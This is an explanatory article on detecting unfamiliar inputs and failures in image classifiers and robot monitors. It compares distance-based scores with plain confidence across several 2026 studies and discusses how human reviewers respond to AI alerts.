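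Detecting unfamiliar inputs and preventing errors can be very different goals, as the daily stream shows. Suppose the model makes 3,960 errors on familiar inputs, an error rate of 4%, and 500 on unfamiliar ones, a rate of 50%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would prevent 11% of all the errors, and the model would have answered half of the cases sent to reviewers correctly. The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the smaller their share of the errors will usually be.

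Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared a distance score with plain confidence for choosing which cases a person reviews. The distance score was the distance to the predicted class's center, with each feature scaled by its spread. The model, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The table shows how many of those errors went unreviewed at each level of coverage. The combined score also uses the entropy of the probabilities.

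| Score | 50% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
| Distance to center | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| Combined | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

People reviewing the 1,000 least trusted images would see 425 of the 708 errors if the images were ranked by top probability, and 247 if they were ranked by distance. Adding distance to confidence made the ranking worse, most of all among the system's most confident predictions. Gogulapati suspects that small, noisy differences in distance reordered the many confident predictions, but didn't test this.

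Gogulapati also calculated which thresholds could keep selective risk below 5% with high confidence. Unlike a conformal p-value, this calculation requires calibration images with correct labels, which are needed to count the model's mistakes. With 1,000 labeled images, a rule based on the top probability could accept 84.8% of the test images, while a rule based on distance could accept only 62.0%. With 250 labeled images, the top-probability rule could still accept 70.8%, but no distance threshold met the 5% limit with high confidence. A worse ranking puts more errors among the accepted images, so it takes more labels to show with high confidence that the risk is below 5%.

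The study covers one training run, a simple distance and no unfamiliar images. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests a much wider range. Its networks classify ImageNet, and its test images belong to ImageNet classes but look unusual. They include 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, difficult natural photographs, and artistic renditions. Every image has a correct answer, so the task is to detect when the network's answer is wrong. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over these 77 tests, for three of the five main networks.

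| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbor | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 45.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| fDBD | 81.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 |

Plain confidence beat every distance score on all three networks. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. Mahalanobis++, the most consistent detector of unfamiliar images in Müller and Hein's comparison, was hardly better here.

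CIFAR-100 is an exception. There fDBD reached 80.1% and 80.0% on two networks, compared with 79.2% and 78.7% for the top probability. But fDBD uses distances to class boundaries, so this result doesn't support using distances to class centers either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

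Shin and Kim attribute the weak results to redundancy, because an ordinary distance depends mostly on the features that separate classes, and the output layer has already used those features to compute the confidence. Measuring distance relative to the predicted class rather than to all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

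Their own score, CANARY, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, using only images that the network classified correctly. It combines this distance with the top probability, which gets between 70% and 95% of the weight. CANARY's AUROC was 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than plain confidence's on the three networks in the table. Across all five networks, it matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests by a measure of the risk–coverage curve. So distance seems to add a little, but Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't help when an image looks typical of the wrong class.

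### Robots that stop or look again

A flag can change what a robot does before anyone reviews the flag. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. If the monitor detects a known problem, such as a pipe hiding the needle, the robot notes the gauge and returns to it later. If a distant, blurry view doesn't match any known case, the robot zooms in and tries again.

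The monitor has two world models, networks that predict the next video frame. One was trained on successful readings and the other on known failures. Each has its own threshold, the first calibrated on 45 videos of successes and the second on 37 videos of failures. A video counts as out-of-distribution if its scores exceed both thresholds. The team compared seven scores on 45 new successes, 37 new failures and 53 unfamiliar videos with glare, shadows or blur.

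The Mahalanobis distance flagged all 53 unfamiliar videos at every threshold, even when the threshold was the highest calibration score. The team still preferred another score, the difference between the predicted and actual representation of the next frame. With thresholds that accepted 90% of the calibration videos, this score correctly classified 91% of the unfamiliar videos, 92% of the failures and 91% of the successes. It flagged only 77% of the unfamiliar videos when the thresholds accepted 95% of the calibration videos, and none when they accepted 100%.

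The Mahalanobis distance was rejected because it overfitted its calibration set. With few examples and many dimensions, the estimated variance in some directions is close to zero. Suppose the calibration successes have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in one direction. A new success that differs from their mean by 0.1 is then ten standard deviations away, although nothing is wrong with it. Methods that stabilize the variances reduced this problem but also made familiar and unfamiliar videos harder to tell apart.

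The published figures don't show how many false alarms this caused. For familiar videos, the Mahalanobis accuracy is exactly 90%, 95% and 100% at the three thresholds, the same as the share of calibration videos each threshold accepts. Since 90% of 45 videos is 40.5, these percentages can't come from counting test videos. The Mahalanobis score may also have reflected the general look of the scene rather than anything going wrong. The videos last about ten seconds, and on familiar ones the score crossed a threshold about nine seconds before a human observer could tell the outcome.

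*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and plans a short sequence of movements, with a separate feature vector for each step. VLA-FAIL computes the mean and covariance of each step's feature vectors from the fine-tuning data, and scores a plan by the largest squared Mahalanobis distance among its steps.

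These models start each plan from random noise, which would also affect the features, so the monitor always uses the same noise. A separate score measures how much each new plan contradicts the previous one where they overlap. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

The team tested two models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, on six real tasks with about 80 attempts each. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of failures caught. Using separate statistics for each step helped a lot, raising the area from 0.67 to 1.00 on a kitchen task with X-VLA. But averaged over the six tasks with π0.5, distance alone scored 0.72, lower than the contradiction score at 0.83 or the two combined at 0.77. Distance tended to raise alarms earlier but less accurately. Precision depends on how often the robot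 fails, so these figures don't carry over to a robot that rarely fails.

The results are quite different when the monitor has to use a fixed threshold. The team calibrated each threshold on 20 successful attempts and allowed 5% false alarms. The table shows the percentage of failures the monitor caught on five of the tasks.

| Task | X-VLA, distance | X-VLA, both scores | π0.5, distance | π0.5, both scores |
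|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 7 | 52 | 3 | 82 |
| Drawer | 96 | 96 | 61 | 69 |
| Kitchen | 100 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| Stack T | 87 | 89 | 53 | 66 |
| Mixer | 89 | 92 | 24 | 33 |

On the kitchen task, the same distance score flagged every failure of one model but almost none of the other's. With 20 calibration attempts and a 5% limit on false alarms, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, so one successful attempt with an unusually high score can push it far too high. Seligmann and colleagues also attribute the low detection rates to this. The conformal bound may still hold in all these cases, because it limits only false alarms.

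They also warn that the monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans look normal. They say operators can't rely on the monitor alone where people are at risk.

A distance score can also become less accurate on new tasks. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested monitors on simulated tasks that were either in the monitor's training data or new to it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a monitor's accuracy on failed attempts and on successful ones, so guessing gives 50%. With a model called OpenVLA, balanced accuracy for the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% on known tasks to 51.3% on new ones. A likely reason is that everything about a new task is unfamiliar, whether the robot succeeds or not.

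Their own monitor learns from whole attempts labeled as successes or failures, and it scored 85.2% and 83.4%. It needs recorded failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

### What reviewers do with a flag

Everything so far assumes that a person who receives an alert handles the case well. Few controlled studies, if any, seem to have examined how people act when an input is flagged as unfamiliar. The closest evidence comes from medicine and concerns other kinds of AI advice.

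In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of scans that an AI system had outlined, with or without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These averages can't show whether trust rose for good outlines and fell for bad ones, as an overseer would want. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a certainty display for breast images, but the paper states that its uncertainty measure doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs. The study also showed the display only together with a heatmap, so it couldn't isolate the display's effect.

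People sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified cases before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the answer was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. A flag could help if it made them discount the AI's wrong answers, but the experiment didn't include one.

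The absence of a flag may also affect reviewers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that both missing and incorrect AI prompts influence radiologists in experiments, though it finds only limited evidence of harm in practice. If reviewers relax when they see no flag, the 600 unfamiliar inputs that the weaker detector misses each day could get less attention than they would without a detector.

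Reviewers may also adjust to how often an alert turns out to be real. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists flagged 34% of the mammograms. In a study where cancer was much more common, other radiologists flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. Without AI, the radiologists in the study caught 84% of the cancers, compared with 64% in ordinary screening, but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, compared with 96%. Different radiologists read the mammograms in each setting, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

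If reviewers of unfamiliarity flags behave similarly, an experiment in which half the alerts are real would overstate how seriously reviewers take alerts when 7.5% are real. A useful trial would show reviewers mostly false alerts, as a working system does, and count both the wrong outputs they correct and the correct outputs they overturn.
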